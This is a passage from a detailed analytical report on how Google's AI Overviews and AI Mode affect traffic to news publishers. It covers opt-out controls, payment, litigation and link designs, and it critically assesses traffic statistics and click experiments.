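Publishers who disliked AI Overviews had long been unable to keep their articles out of Google's AI answers without also disappearing from Google Search. Google collects pages for both with the same crawler, a program that visits websites and copies their content, so blocking it removed a newspaper from both. The European Publishers Council called this a forced choice in its complaint to the European Commission, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI Overviews killed 58 per cent of publisher clicks* (2026).

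In June Google began testing a switch in Search Console that separates the two. A site that uses it no longer appears in AI Overviews or AI Mode or gets visits from them, and Google doesn't use its pages to write the answers. Google promised not to use the choice as a ranking signal in its other search results. Like the impression reports, the switch went first to some UK site owners and began reaching the rest of the world on 31 August.

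By October Google had therefore met the basic demand, but the CMA's requirement goes further. Publishers must be able to withhold their content from training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, as well as from grounding, in which Google uses particular pages to write or check an answer. These controls must also cover Google's AI products outside search, such as its Gemini assistant. Google may not bypass a publisher's choice by acquiring the same content elsewhere, or rank the publisher lower because of that choice.

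Within search, the controls over grounding must work for sections of a site and, from March, for single pages. A newspaper could then keep its restaurant reviews out of AI answers, perhaps to license them to someone else, while leaving its match reports in. The Financial Times and the News Media Association told the CMA that page-level control would help publishers negotiate terms. The Guardian's owner and the News Media Association argued that Google could offer this through a simple tag on each page. Google agreed page-level control was feasible but told the CMA it needed the full nine months, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today*.

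Publishers also persuaded the CMA to add fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on selected material, to the final version of its proposal. The Financial Times, the European Publishers Council and DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, were among those who warned that Google could fall back on fine-tuning when publishers withheld their pages from grounding.

Publishers didn't get separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode. The News/Media Alliance and the Professional Publishers Association (PPA), a British trade body, had argued that the two products work differently, and that publishers might feel unable to leave AI Overviews, which are prominent on the results page, and so have to accept AI Mode too. The CMA saw no convincing case for finer controls at this stage. The PPA welcomed the rules on fine-tuning and single pages but said the regulator had not adopted some of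 its key recommendations.

It is unclear how many publishers will use the switch. The Next Web reported in May that a third of publishers in one survey planned to block AI Overviews once they could. In July, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) reported a call at an industry event for publishers to opt out.

However, a publisher may achieve little by being the only one to withdraw from AI answers. If Google can write an answer about a rail strike from five newspapers and one withdraws, it can still use the other four. The fifth loses any visits from the AI answer and regains only the readers who scroll down to the ordinary results. If most newspapers withdrew, the answer might be noticeably worse, and Google would have more reason to offer them money. Publishers therefore have more to gain by withdrawing together, but each might prefer to stay while its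 rivals withdraw.

Google let publishers leave, but until December it did not give them the click data to show how many visits they would lose, which made the decision harder.

### Payment

More links earn publishers money only if readers click them. Payment for the use of their articles would bring in money even when nobody clicks, so better links don't settle the dispute over compensation.

Google had begun to address this before October. In June, Brooker (2026) reported in *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* that it was exploring new types of AI partnership. In September it started a pilot that pays publishers for content used in Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews (Schwartz, 2026, *Unusual Google Search Ranking Volatility, Ad Tech Monopoly Remedies*). Google pays when a publisher's content "significantly contributes" to some AI answers (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge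 dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*), so payment depends on what counts as significant. A local paper that alone reported a factory closure would presumably qualify if Google summarised its story, but one of twenty papers covering an election result might not.

Tobitt reported in July that Google's new deals paid publishers but prevented them from opting out of its AI features. Those deals came before the pilot, which may have different terms. The UK now requires Google not to "seek to prevent" publishers from using the controls, and the CMA may have to decide how that applies to a contract a publisher has signed willingly. Google could reasonably argue that it needs some assurance that a publisher it pays won't opt out soon after signing.

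The CMA is trying to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations with Google and hasn't ordered the company to pay them. A newspaper that can withhold its articles is better placed to negotiate payment for them. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said publishers needed "appropriate bargaining power" over how their content is used. The regulator has also said it will introduce further measures, if necessary, to secure a "fair exchange of value". This approach may work for a large publishing group whose absence Google would notice, but a small site has much less leverage.

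### The Penske lawsuit

In the United States, publishers tried to get similar results through the courts. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, Variety and Billboard, and the education company Chegg both sued Google in 2025. They argued that Google used its dominance in search to make them supply content for AI answers, which reduced visits to their sites.

Their case relied partly on the antitrust concept of reciprocal dealing, in which a powerful company agrees to one transaction only if the other side accepts a second. Penske described an old exchange in which publishers let Google list their pages and Google sent them readers. In February 2026 it told the court that Google was now using its search monopoly to force publishers to supply content for AI as well, according to PPC Land's *Penske Media says Google's forced choice broke longstanding web bargain*. In its reply, Google mocked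 the exchange as "some unspoken, unwritten 'bargain'", as quoted in MLex's *Google files reply supporting dismissal of Penske Media's US antitrust claims* (2026). Google also argued that it had no duty to list publishers' content on their preferred terms.

Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both cases on 30 September, two weeks before Google announced the new links. He wrote that the companies had shown only a hope of receiving traffic, with no negotiated terms or commitments, and that "an expectation is not an agreement". In his next sentence, quoted in *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed* (Bryant, 2026), he said that this was "simply how a general search engine works".

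At this stage a US court asks whether the alleged facts, if true, would amount to a valid claim, so Mehta didn't decide whether AI Overviews had lost Penske any readers. According to Rao (2026), in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, Mehta wrote that he was not "unsympathetic" to publishers, whose content Google "takes and repurposes without compensation", but thought the problem might be one for Congress or regulators. Kint cited that sympathy in his statement of 1 October and said someone with authority had to act.

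Penske and Chegg can appeal, though neither appears to have done so by early December. Similar suits by two newspaper companies, Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers, had failed in March. The ruling leaves open whether Google's use of articles breaches copyright, which publishers could argue in a separate case. But it rejects Penske's theory that Google owes American publishers a particular amount of traffic, so Google could move the October links back down the page without breaking any bargain that Mehta recognised.

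### The European investigation

The European Commission is examining similar complaints under EU competition law. According to The Next Web, it is investigating whether Google uses publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate compensation, and whether publishers can refuse only by giving up their place in Google Search. The Commission is separately deciding what search data Google must share with rival search engines and chatbots, but that decision has little to do with publishers' traffic.

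The investigation was open in May, and publishers were still bringing complaints at the end of October, so the Commission had probably not settled it by then. White (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and AI Mode*, listed a complaint by five organisations, apparently the French one that Burnod reported. That complaint followed one that France's daily newspapers had made to their national competition authority in August.

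Google can now answer the complaint about choice better than the one about compensation. It can point to the worldwide switch as proof that publishers are free to refuse, although the Commission might still ask whether the switch is precise enough and whether Google left publishers without one for too long. On compensation, it can offer only a pilot and its private deals. Placing links higher doesn't directly address either complaint. Google could argue that the visits those links bring are a form of compensation, but it would need to show how many there are to be convincing.

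### Reid's argument

Google has argued more broadly that AI search is good for websites. In June it said that people who use its AI features are more satisfied and search more often, and that this gives publishers new chances to reach them. AI Overviews then had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than one billion. More searching could make up for a lower click-through rate. If 1,000 searches at 10% became 1,300 searches at 8%, websites would get 104 visits instead of 100. Google didn't publish the figures needed to check whether extra searches have made up for lower click-through rates.

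Liz Reid developed the argument in the podcast interview that Schwartz reported on 24 November. She said that people want the web as well as AI, but want some kinds of web page much more than others. A page that exists only to give the time zone in Japan is no longer very useful, she said, but someone who used to spend an hour a week reading fashion blogs still wants to hear from people whose opinions they value. Reid saw continuing demand for personal experience and in-depth research, and less interest in "very shallow surface level reporting".

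Her distinction makes sense as an account of what readers want. An AI answer can replace a page that is useful only for one fact, but it can't easily replace a writer people enjoy reading. However, the fashion reader in her example already knows which blogs to visit and may not need Google to find them. The passages Schwartz quoted also include no click figures, so they don't show how often people open a link after reading an AI answer.

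News fits her two categories badly. A reporter may spend three months establishing that a minister lied about a contract, and an AI answer can then convey the main finding in one sentence. The work was deep and expensive, but many readers will want only the sentence. Reid's advice to publish original material would not protect the newspaper, and a link beside the sentence would help only if enough readers wanted the rest of the story. Publishers also have their strongest argument for payment here, because Google's answer would depend on their work whether or not anyone clicked.

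## Where the links in AI answers lead

A publisher gains a reader only when a link opens the publisher's own page, but some links in Google's AI answers open another Google page first. Three weeks before the October announcement, Southern (2026) pointed out in *Google AI Overviews Have More Links, But Not All Reach The Web* that Google describes several kinds of link display in AI Overviews, which lead to different places. Observers who clicked the links reached publishers' pages, Search profiles, AI Mode or ordinary Google results.

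### Links that stay on Google

In March 2025 Sachin Patel noticed that some underlined words in AI Overviews were links. Clicking them opened a new Google search, while the small link icons nearby opened a side panel with links to publishers' sites, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews caught linking back to its own search results*. About a month later Google made the underlined words an official feature. In a statement printed in Search Engine Roundtable's *Official* (2025), Google compared them with "People also search for", its long-standing list of related searches, and said people had found them helpful in testing.

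A study that Search Engine Journal covered in 2025 found that 43% of AI Overviews linked back to Google. The figure counts AI Overviews, not individual links. A reader who lands on a page of Google search results can still reach a publisher with a second click.

On 21 September 2026, Gagan Ghotra, an SEO specialist, filmed links at the bottom of an AI Overview that looked like ordinary links to websites. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Overview Links Taking You To AI Mode Over Web Pages* that clicking one put a follow-up question to AI Mode. Ghotra called the links another tactic to push users out of the usual search results and into AI Mode.

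Suggested follow-up questions can be useful, but these links looked like links to other websites. A reader who clicked one expecting a gardening site would get a second AI answer and stay on Google. The second answer also has links, but after two AI answers the reader may well have what they came for. Ghotra described the links as a test, so few people may have seen them.

Link labels can also mislead. In AI answers, "Dive Deeper" is the heading above the related articles that received thumbnails in October, and those links go to other sites. In September, Google was testing a "Dive deeper" button in Discover. Sharma (2026) reports in *Google Discover now wants you to read and see less* that the button opens an AI-generated overview of the topic instead of the article or video in the reader's feed. The overview can include links to the original reporting, so readers can still reach it with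 one more click. Google said the button would let people explore a topic without having to jump between webpages, but each of those jumps could be a visit to a publisher.

### Search profiles

Google launched Search profiles in June 2026. In *Google Launches Search Profiles For Creators With 100K Followers*, Southern (2026) described them as customisable pages for a creator's articles, social posts and followers, available at first only in the United States. In September Google published instructions for adding a Search profile badge. In *Google Search Profile Badges Expose The Publisher Traffic Crisis*, Montti (2026) connected the badge with publishers' lost traffic and wrote that Search was becoming a destination for following creators and publishers. A newspaper that puts the badge on its website is inviting readers already there to follow it on Google instead.

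The October test extended this to AI Mode, where clicking a creator's or publisher's name on a video result opens the profile. Schwartz objected that these links go to Google pages first. For example, if 100 people click a gardener's name and 40 of them click again from the profile to the gardener's website, the website gets 40 visits instead of the 100 a direct link would have brought.

But the names weren't clickable before the test, so those 40 visits would still be a gain. Some of the other 60 people might follow the gardener and read an article later. Many video creators earn their money from views on YouTube, which Google owns, and may care less than a newspaper about visits to a website. Schwartz's objection is strongest for publishers that have their own site and earn their money from its visitors. Google could address it by linking the name to the site and offering the profile as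 a second option.

Small publishers may not get even the indirect route, because at launch Google limited profiles to creators with at least 100,000 followers, which few local newspapers have.

### From a question to a publisher's page

In November, Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* explained how Google decides which pages to link, and Schwartz quoted the main steps. They are easier to follow with an example from Google's guide for site owners: "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds".

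Google first runs an ordinary search and checks that the ranked results are relevant. It then gives the AI model short extracts from those pages, called snippets, as the basis for the answer. Site owners can forbid Google to show extracts from a page. AI Overviews don't link to pages with that restriction, as Dobler told German site owners in *AI Overviews verlinken nur Seiten, die Google mit Textauszug anzeigen darf* (2026).

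The model may then run related searches, a technique Google calls query fan-out. For the lawn question, these might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". This can help specialised sites. A page about pulling weeds by hand might rank too low for the original question but still get a link because it ranks near the top for "remove weeds without chemicals".

Next, the model writes the answer from the pages it found and links to those that support what it wrote. Google calls this corroboration. Which of several good pages gets the link hardly matters for a question about a lawn, but it can matter a lot for news. If one newspaper reveals that a hospital hid a series of deaths and ten others rewrite the story, all eleven articles support the sentence in the AI answer. Google's ranking may favour the original, but the steps Schwartz quoted don't guarantee it the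 link.

Google decides which supporting links to show and whether to present them as inline icons, grouped cards or expanding carousels. It says it shows links "where they're most helpful to people as they explore a topic", and that it balances relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources. These criteria don't include how likely people are to click. Google could follow them and still send publishers few readers if the most helpful places for links are ones where people seldom need to click.

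Someone who wants to know when to spread weedkiller reads down the answer to the relevant sentence, sees a gardening site's link beside it and clicks. If the October change works as Google described, the reader will more often find such a link near the top of the answer and scroll less, but will still need one click to visit the site.

The changes save the most steps for someone who needs an official page. A traveller who asks AI Mode about an airline refund may see the airline's refund page above the answer and click through without reading the answer. A travel magazine with an article about refunds might lose a visit as a result.

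Other links put a Google page in between. This table gives the fewest clicks each one needs to bring a reader from an AI answer to an outside website:

| Link in the AI answer | What opens first | Fewest clicks to a website |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inline link to a single site | The website | 1 |
| Official page at the top (October test) | The website | 1 |
| Article in a news carousel | The website | 1 |
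| Related article with a thumbnail | The website | 1 |
| Link icon with a side panel (2025 design) | A list of sources on Google | 2 |
| Underlined term | A new Google search | 2 |
| Follow-up question (September test) | An AI Mode answer | 2 |
| Name on a video result (October test) | A Search profile | 2 |

Most of the October changes make links that already took one click easier to find or more attractive. Only the names on videos add a new route through a Google page. The extra click may matter little to a determined reader, but it gives a mildly curious one another chance to stop.

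### The Discover fault

Eight days after announcing more prominent links in search, Google appeared to be removing some from Discover. Since 2025 Discover has shown some stories as cards with an AI summary and a button that lists the sources. Tapping the button normally opens a small feed of the articles behind the summary. On 23 October Damien Andell, who watches Discover closely, posted on X that Google had started a test in which the button did nothing. He also found the setting responsible, `disable_aio_sources_button_tap`.

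In *Google Discover Testing Disabling Clicks In Sources Section*, Schwartz (2026) could not reproduce the fault. He wrote, "This has to be a bug, right?" and asked whether Google was really taking more clicks away from publishers. Position Zéro's *Discover teste un bouton de sources IA désactivé* (2026) noted that Andell had described one button, not the removal of every link in the feed. His screenshot also showed a separate label for 9to5Google's site on the card's main image, and that label might still have worked.

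Within days, Rajan Patel of Google responded on X that the disabled clicks were a bug in an experiment that had been turned off, Southern reported in Search Engine Journal on 27 October.

Patel's explanation is plausible, and the quick reversal supports it, although it doesn't explain what the experiment was for or how many people were in it. The setting's name suggests that someone deliberately built a switch to disable taps on the sources button, but the effect on publishers could still have been accidental. For example, an experiment might have disabled the button because tapping anywhere on the card was supposed to open the sources, and then failed to make the rest of the card respond.

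The fault is therefore poor evidence that Google wanted to cut publishers' clicks. The "Dive deeper" test in Discover is better evidence of where Google's interests differ from publishers', because Google acknowledged the design and gave a reason for it.

### What screenshots can prove

Much of what outsiders know about these links comes from people like Patel, Ghotra and Andell posting what they saw. A genuine screenshot proves that Google showed a certain display to at least one person, but not where a link leads, as Position Zéro pointed out about the label on the Discover card. Ghotra's video could prove where a link led because it showed the click and the AI Mode page that followed.

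Neither kind of image shows how often a display appears or whether it will last. Google tests designs on some of its users, so two people who type the same question can see different pages. Schwartz's failure to reproduce the Discover fault therefore doesn't mean Andell was wrong. The underlined words that Sachin Patel found became a permanent feature in about a month, while the broken button in Discover disappeared within days.

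Peec AI runs many searches and counts how often links appear. In September, the company's Malte Landwehr published a chart in which the share of AI Overviews with external links rose from almost 0% to over 25%. In *Google AI Overviews Showing More External Links*, Schwartz (2026) wrote that this didn't "feel" right to him but that he should share it because he usually reported the opposite. He also disclosed a small investment in Peec AI, which gives him a reason to publicise its data, but not to prefer one result over another.

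His doubt was reasonable, because Google had been placing links within AI Overviews since 2024. A starting point near 0% makes sense only if Peec AI was counting something narrower, perhaps words in the answer that link directly to an outside site.

Landwehr's chart also makes it harder to interpret his colleague David Konitzny's finding that links moved down the answer between September and November. Schwartz reported that, in Konitzny's data, the share of answers whose first inline link was in the top third fell from about 77% to 52%. But in Landwehr's data, only a little over a quarter of AI Overviews contained any external links in September. The two September figures can't describe the same links as a share of the same answers. Konitzny may have counted inline links that lead to Google, or left out AI Overviews with no inline link.

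If Konitzny left out AI Overviews without inline links, his percentages could fall while publishers gained. For example, if 25 of 100 AI Overviews had an inline link in September, and 19 of those had one in the first third, his figure would be 76%. If 50 of 100 had an inline link in November, and 26 of those had one in the first third, it would be 52%. That is almost exactly the drop he reported, yet the number of AI Overviews with a link near the top would have risen from 19 to 26. Until Peec AI explains what it counted, his finding is a weaker objection to Google's promise than it first appears.

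In the 2025 study that Search Engine Journal covered, longer AI Overviews cited more sources but had more text per source. Those of under 600 characters cited about five sources, with at most 120 characters per source, while those of over 6,600 characters cited about 28, with at least 235 characters per source. If Google lengthened its answers, the number of links would rise, but readers would have to get through more text between them.

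Better counting could settle these questions about what Google displays, but it couldn't show how many people click the links, because Peec AI collects only the answers to searches it runs itself.

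## Measurements of publisher traffic

Coverage of the October changes relied mainly on Chartbeat's figures and an estimate by Ahrefs, neither of which measured the new links. Chartbeat's software runs on publishers' own pages and records each page view and the link that led to it. Ahrefs bases its estimate on click-through rates.

### Chartbeat's 40%

*Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) says that Al Bayan's figure for the fall in Google referrals comes from Chartbeat's annual playbook, which covers hundreds of publishers. Combined with the previous year's smaller fall, it leaves referrals from Google Search at 47% of their July 2024 level. Al Bayan also reports a consistent drop in Google Search's share of all page views, from about 9% to 5% over the same two years.

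One-year falls depend heavily on the starting month. The Reuters Institute found a 33% fall from November 2024 to November 2025 in Chartbeat data from more than 2,500 news sites, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* that the fall from May 2023 was only 21%. If the sites got 100 visits from Google in May 2023, they got about 118 in November 2024 and 79 a year later. The US presidential election was in November 2024, so the 33% probably includes the end of an unusually busy period. That explanation works less well for the 40% figure, because the men's football World Cup ran well into July 2026.

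Publishers lost much less traffic overall. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) reports that average weekly page views across its network fell about 6%, from 7.64 billion in 2024 to 7.19 billion in 2025. Chartbeat called this normal variation, since 2024 had so many elections. Page views that began on another page of the same site rose from about 38% of the total to 41%, so a site could lose visitors but keep its page views fairly steady if each remaining visitor read more. PPC Land reported that Condé Nast's revenue rose in 2025 even though search had fallen from a majority of its visits to 25%.

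The often-quoted 60% fall in search referrals applies only to small sites, those with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day. Medium-sized sites lost 47% and large ones 22%. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) gave these as falls over two years, but Chartbeat labels them year over year in its own report. A 60% fall over two years would be about 37% a year.

Chartbeat's regional data show that North American publishers got 12% of their page views from search in the third quarter of 2026, down from 21% a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*). The share fell in nine of ten regions and rose only in Africa, from 41% to 46%.

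Southern (2026) pointed out in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* that a lower share doesn't prove that search sent fewer readers. If a site's total page views grow from 1,000 to 1,600 while search still brings 200, search's share drops from 20% to 12.5%. But Chartbeat described total traffic as steady, so most of the drop in share is probably a real loss of search traffic.

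Even the lowest regional share, 12%, is more than double the 5% for Google Search in July, so the two figures must measure different things. Chartbeat's March report treats Discover as part of search, and the regional shares may too. Including Discover can change the conclusion. Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat*, from August 2025, reported stable Google traffic at 565 US and UK news sites. It took this as the first outside support for Google's claim that clicks were holding up, but noted that the data included Discover.

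### Ahrefs' 58%

Ahrefs' estimate is about individual search results. *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* (Law, 2026) covers 150,000 search phrases that brought up an AI Overview in December 2025 and 150,000 informational phrases that didn't. It uses Search Console data to compare the top result's average desktop click-through rate in December 2023, before AI Overviews, with the rate in December 2025.

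For phrases without an AI Overview, the rate fell from 7.6% to 3.9%. For phrases with one, it fell from 7.3% to 1.6%. Law assumed that the second group would otherwise have fallen in the same proportion as the first:

- Predicted rate without AI Overviews: 7.26% × (3.89 ÷ 7.57) ≈ 3.73%
- Gap between actual and predicted: (1.57 − 3.73) ÷ 3.73 ≈ −58%

The 58% is the gap between the actual click rate and the rate predicted without AI Overviews. The full fall since 2023 was 78%, and much of that decline also occurred in searches without AI Overviews. Law blurred this distinction when he wrote that Google keeps 58 of every 100 clicks a top page could "historically" earn. By his numbers, 100 clicks in 2023 would have fallen to 51 without AI Overviews and fell to 22 with them.

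The weak point is the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have moved together. Google decides which searches get an AI Overview, and it may favour questions that a short answer settles. People might have stopped clicking on results for those questions anyway, for instance because they had started asking a chatbot. Experiments that hide AI Overviews from randomly chosen users avoid this problem. Law wrote that AI Overviews correlate with lower clickthrough rates, although he used a title stating that they reduce clicks. The gap was also smaller further down the page, at 51% for the second result and 19% for the tenth.

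By May, the finding was being described more broadly. The Next Web ran a headline saying that AI Overviews had "killed 58 per cent of publisher clicks", and Ahrefs itself said in a press release that they reduced websites' clicks by 58%. Suppose a newspaper gets 1,000 clicks from Google, 200 of them from top results on desktop searches that now bring up an AI Overview. If it lost 58% of those 200, it would lose 116 clicks, or under 12% of the total.

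Click-through rates levelled off in early 2026 in at least one series, Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), which had predicted a further decline. The study covers 53 brands and 2.43 billion impressions. Its sample consists of brands, so news sites may have fared differently.

### Figures from autumn 2026

SE Ranking, another maker of SEO software, compared click-through rates in 2025 and 2026 across 33,553 sites (Position Zéro, *Google : le CTR de la première position a chuté de 44 %*, 2026). The top result's rate fell from 15.9% to 9% (Seyfferth, *Auf Googles Platz 1 sinkt die Klickrate am Desktop auf 2,1 Prozent*, 2026). Nearly all of the fall was on desktop, where the rate dropped 88%, compared with 3% on mobile (Goodwin, *Google Position 1 CTR fell 44% in 2026*, 2026).

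The second result now has a higher desktop rate than the first, which is odd if the figures reflect only readers' habits. Google's way of counting positions may explain this. Search Console gives every link inside an AI Overview the position of the overview itself, and Law found that about 91% of overviews sit in first position. If SE Ranking used that data, each extra link in an AI answer would add impressions at position one and could lower the average rate even if no site lost readers. More prominent links could then lower this measure.

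Other reports disagree about desktop click-through rates. *Google Desktop CTR Climbs While Mobile Dips, Report Finds* (Southern, 2026) covered a June benchmark in which desktop rates were rising and mobile rates falling. By September, *Google Desktop CTR Fell In Q2 While Mobile Rose, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reported the reverse, based on a comparison that spanned the end of a logging error in Search Console. I would put little weight on any desktop figure from such a comparison.

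Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, IGN and PCMag, told investors on 6 November that its Google referrals fell about 37% in the third quarter, after falling about 23% a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic*). Its content had also appeared about 2.7 billion times in AI Overviews and AI Mode, close to ten times its clicks from Google Search. This ratio isn't a click-through rate, because the clicks come from all of Google Search and the appearances only from AI answers.

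The British publisher DMG Media told the CMA that its click-through rates fell by as much as 89% in 2025, a worst-case figure, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026) describes a study of eight publishers, and the halving is a projection for the period up to the third quarter of 2027.

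### What each percentage counts

| Source | What it counts | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Al Bayan, from Chartbeat | Referrals from Google Search | July 2025 to July 2026 | −40.2% |
| Axios, from Chartbeat | Search referrals to small sites | Two years | −60% |
| Rijo, from Chartbeat | Search's share of North American page views | Third quarter, 2025 to 2026 | 21% to 12% |
| Law | Desktop click-through rate of the top result with an AI Overview | December 2025 against a prediction | −58% |
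| Goodwin, from SE Ranking | Click-through rate of the top result | 2025 to 2026 | −44% |
| Rijo, from Ziff Davis | Google referrals to one company | Third quarter, 2025 to 2026 | −37% |

The 58% and the 40% measure different losses. A site's visits from Google depend on how many people search, how often its pages appear, how high they rank and how often people click. A newspaper's click-through rate could hold steady while its visits fell 40% because Google had started showing its pages less often. It would therefore make no sense to average the figures or to treat the spread from 37% to 60% as a range of uncertainty.

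### Other reasons for the losses

USA TODAY Co., formerly Gannett, had 161 million monthly visitors in the third quarter, down from 187 million. Advertising revenue that depends on visitors from search fell 32%. According to Rijo, the company blamed fewer search referrals, the loss of an advertising partner, and a Google spam policy, in force since 15 June, against sites that interfere with the browser's Back button. A site that Google ranks lower for breaking such a rule loses readers regardless of what Google does with its AI answers.

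Google Discover is another reason to doubt that AI Overviews explain the whole decline in publisher traffic. Referrals from Discover, as measured by Chartbeat, fell 34.3% in the year to July 2026, after falling 6.6% the year before. Readers see Discover without searching for anything, so AI Overviews can't have reduced those clicks directly, although the AI summaries on some Discover cards may have.

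Some readers have moved to chatbots. UCLA Anderson Review, a business school's research magazine, described a study of how people's browsing changed after they started using AI chatbots. They still used web search to find sites they already knew but tended to stop using it to ask questions. Their total browsing barely changed, and traffic to the 500 biggest sites showed no significant fall, but page requests to the roughly 4.5 million smallest sites fell 41.8%. This could help explain why Chartbeat's small publishers lost the most. Chatbots send publishers few readers, accounting for less than 1% of page views in Chartbeat's network.

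Part of the loss may also be a labelling error. *Google Explains How To Find Search Traffic In Analytics & Logs* (Southern, 2026) reports that some visits from Google reach a site without a referrer, the data that identifies the previous page. Chartbeat counts many visits without a referrer as "dark social", a category made up mostly of visits from links in emails, apps and private messages. That category grew from 7% of traffic in 2024 to 10% in January 2026. If a third of that growth came from Google, it would equal one percentage point of all traffic, a large amount compared with Google Search's 5%. Chartbeat gives no sign that this happened.

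### Google's argument about quality

Google's main reply is that the clicks it still sends are better, as Liz Reid argued in her August 2025 post. Southern, in *Google Expands AI Search Links Without New Click Data*, traced how Google at first had no data to share and later argued that AI answers replace low-value "bounce clicks", visits that people abandon almost at once.

The lost visits may have come from people who would have left within seconds. If 400 of a site's 1,000 visitors from Google used to leave that quickly, and AI answers now satisfy exactly those 400, the site has lost 40% of its visits from Google without losing any real readers. But Google had published no figures for bounce rates or length of visit by the time it changed the links in October, so nobody outside the company could check whether this had happened.

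If the lost visits came from the least interested visitors, the number of Google visitors who stay for, say, 30 seconds should have held steady while the total fell. Publishers could check this themselves. The closest published figure is Chartbeat's average engaged time per page, which fell from 26.7 seconds in 2024 to 24.3 in the first half of 2026, according to Al Bayan. Losing the least interested visitors should have raised that average. However, this is weak evidence against the explanation, because the average covers readers from every source and only a small share of them come from Google Search.

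Publishers that sell advertising also judge the quality of a visit differently, since even a short visit can show an ad. Mike Reed, USA TODAY Co.'s chief executive, called search visitors the lowest-value users by the price advertisers pay per thousand views. That partly supports Google's argument, but the company still cut $100 million from its annual costs.

### After 15 October

Almost all of these measurements end too early to show an effect of the new links. Ahrefs' data end in December 2025 and Chartbeat's annual figures in July 2026. Chartbeat published its third-quarter report on the day of Google's announcement, but that quarter, which Ziff Davis and USA TODAY Co. also reported on, had ended two weeks earlier. SE Ranking's study came out on 30 November and could include some later weeks, but a year-over-year comparison would not separate any effect of the links from everything else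 that changed.

One measurement that certainly falls after the change comes from Election Day in November, when clicks from Google Search to US news publishers rose eightfold and click-through rates climbed from 2.6% to 6.3%, according to *Google Search clicks to news publishers rose 8x on Election Day* (Goodwin, 2026). Google was showing live results and Top Stories that day instead of AI Overviews, so links inside the overviews can't explain the jump. Chartbeat's figures for the last quarter of 2026 will include both the election and a period of fast growth in AI Mode. Goodwin reported that prompts per session in AI Mode had more than doubled since January, so publishers could get more visits from it just because people use it more.

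Google's addition of five kinds of link in May 2026 is a rough precedent for the October changes. Datos and SparkToro, which track a panel of US desktop users, found that the share of searches leading to a click on an unpaid result fell from 44.9% in March to 40% in June, according to EMARKETER's *Google is keeping more search traffic in its own ecosystem*. Clicks to Google's own properties rose from 14.8% to as much as 17.1% in the same quarter. The new links may still have slowed the decline in clicks on unpaid results, but a panel like this can't show whether they did.

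## Experiments on how AI answers affect clicks

In two experiments published in 2026, researchers changed what people saw on Google and counted their clicks. This is much better evidence of how AI answers affect websites than traffic trends are. Both experiments came before the October announcement and tested the AI answers themselves, not the links in them.

Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University ran one of two experiments and described the results in an April 2026 draft, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. Southern mentioned their experiment in Search Engine Journal in May. Stephanie Wang and four colleagues reported the other in *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*, published on 18 August.

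Montti (2026) probably covered Wang's experiment in *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* on 21 September. Montti's summary, that a study of over 1,000 users found fewer clicks and unhappy users, would fit either experiment, but Wang's had come out only a month earlier and found its largest effects in AI Mode. The two experiments are separate studies by different teams, and *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) cites both.

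### Hiding AI Overviews

Agarwal and Sen recruited Americans in January 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. They installed a browser extension that recorded their desktop searches and clicks for two weeks and could alter Google's pages as they loaded.

The extension randomly assigned the 1,065 participants to three groups. It left Google unchanged for 396 of them. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the remaining results up to fill the gap. It sent the other 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. Over 95% of the people in the first two groups later said they had noticed no change or weren't sure, so awareness of what was being tested is unlikely to have affected their clicks.

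Google produced an AI Overview for about 42% of searches. The extension recorded these searches even when it hid the overview, so Agarwal and Sen could compare clicks on them with and without it. People who saw the overviews clicked through to websites 0.38 times per search, and people who didn't see them clicked 0.61 times. The overviews therefore reduced clicks on these searches by 38%, which means that hiding them raised clicks by about 60%. A summary of Southern's May article wrongly gives 38% as the increase from removing the overviews.

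Agarwal and Sen counted clicks to outside websites from anywhere on the page except advertisements, so the 0.38 should include clicks on links inside the overviews. Those links drew far fewer clicks than ordinary results lost.

A June revision of the paper, based on slightly fewer searches, put the reduction at 39.8%, according to PPC Land. The effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is less certain. Among people who stayed for the full two weeks, those who saw overviews averaged 15.95 clicks each on the affected searches, and those without overviews averaged 7.56 more. The standard error was 2.03, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.6 to 11.5 extra clicks per person, or an increase of 22% to 72%.

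The effect is also smaller across all searches, because most didn't produce an overview. People clicked 0.52 times per search with overviews switched on and 0.64 times with them hidden, a reduction of about 19%. This is the better estimate of how much of its total Google traffic a website could lose, although a site that mainly answers factual questions would probably lose more. In the June revision, the effect was clear for searches for information, which made up 71% of the total, but too small or too uncertain to detect when people were looking for a particular site or wanted to buy something.

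The participants were also paid volunteers in one country, all using desktop computers. The experiment can't show how people behave on phones.

### Why random assignment helps

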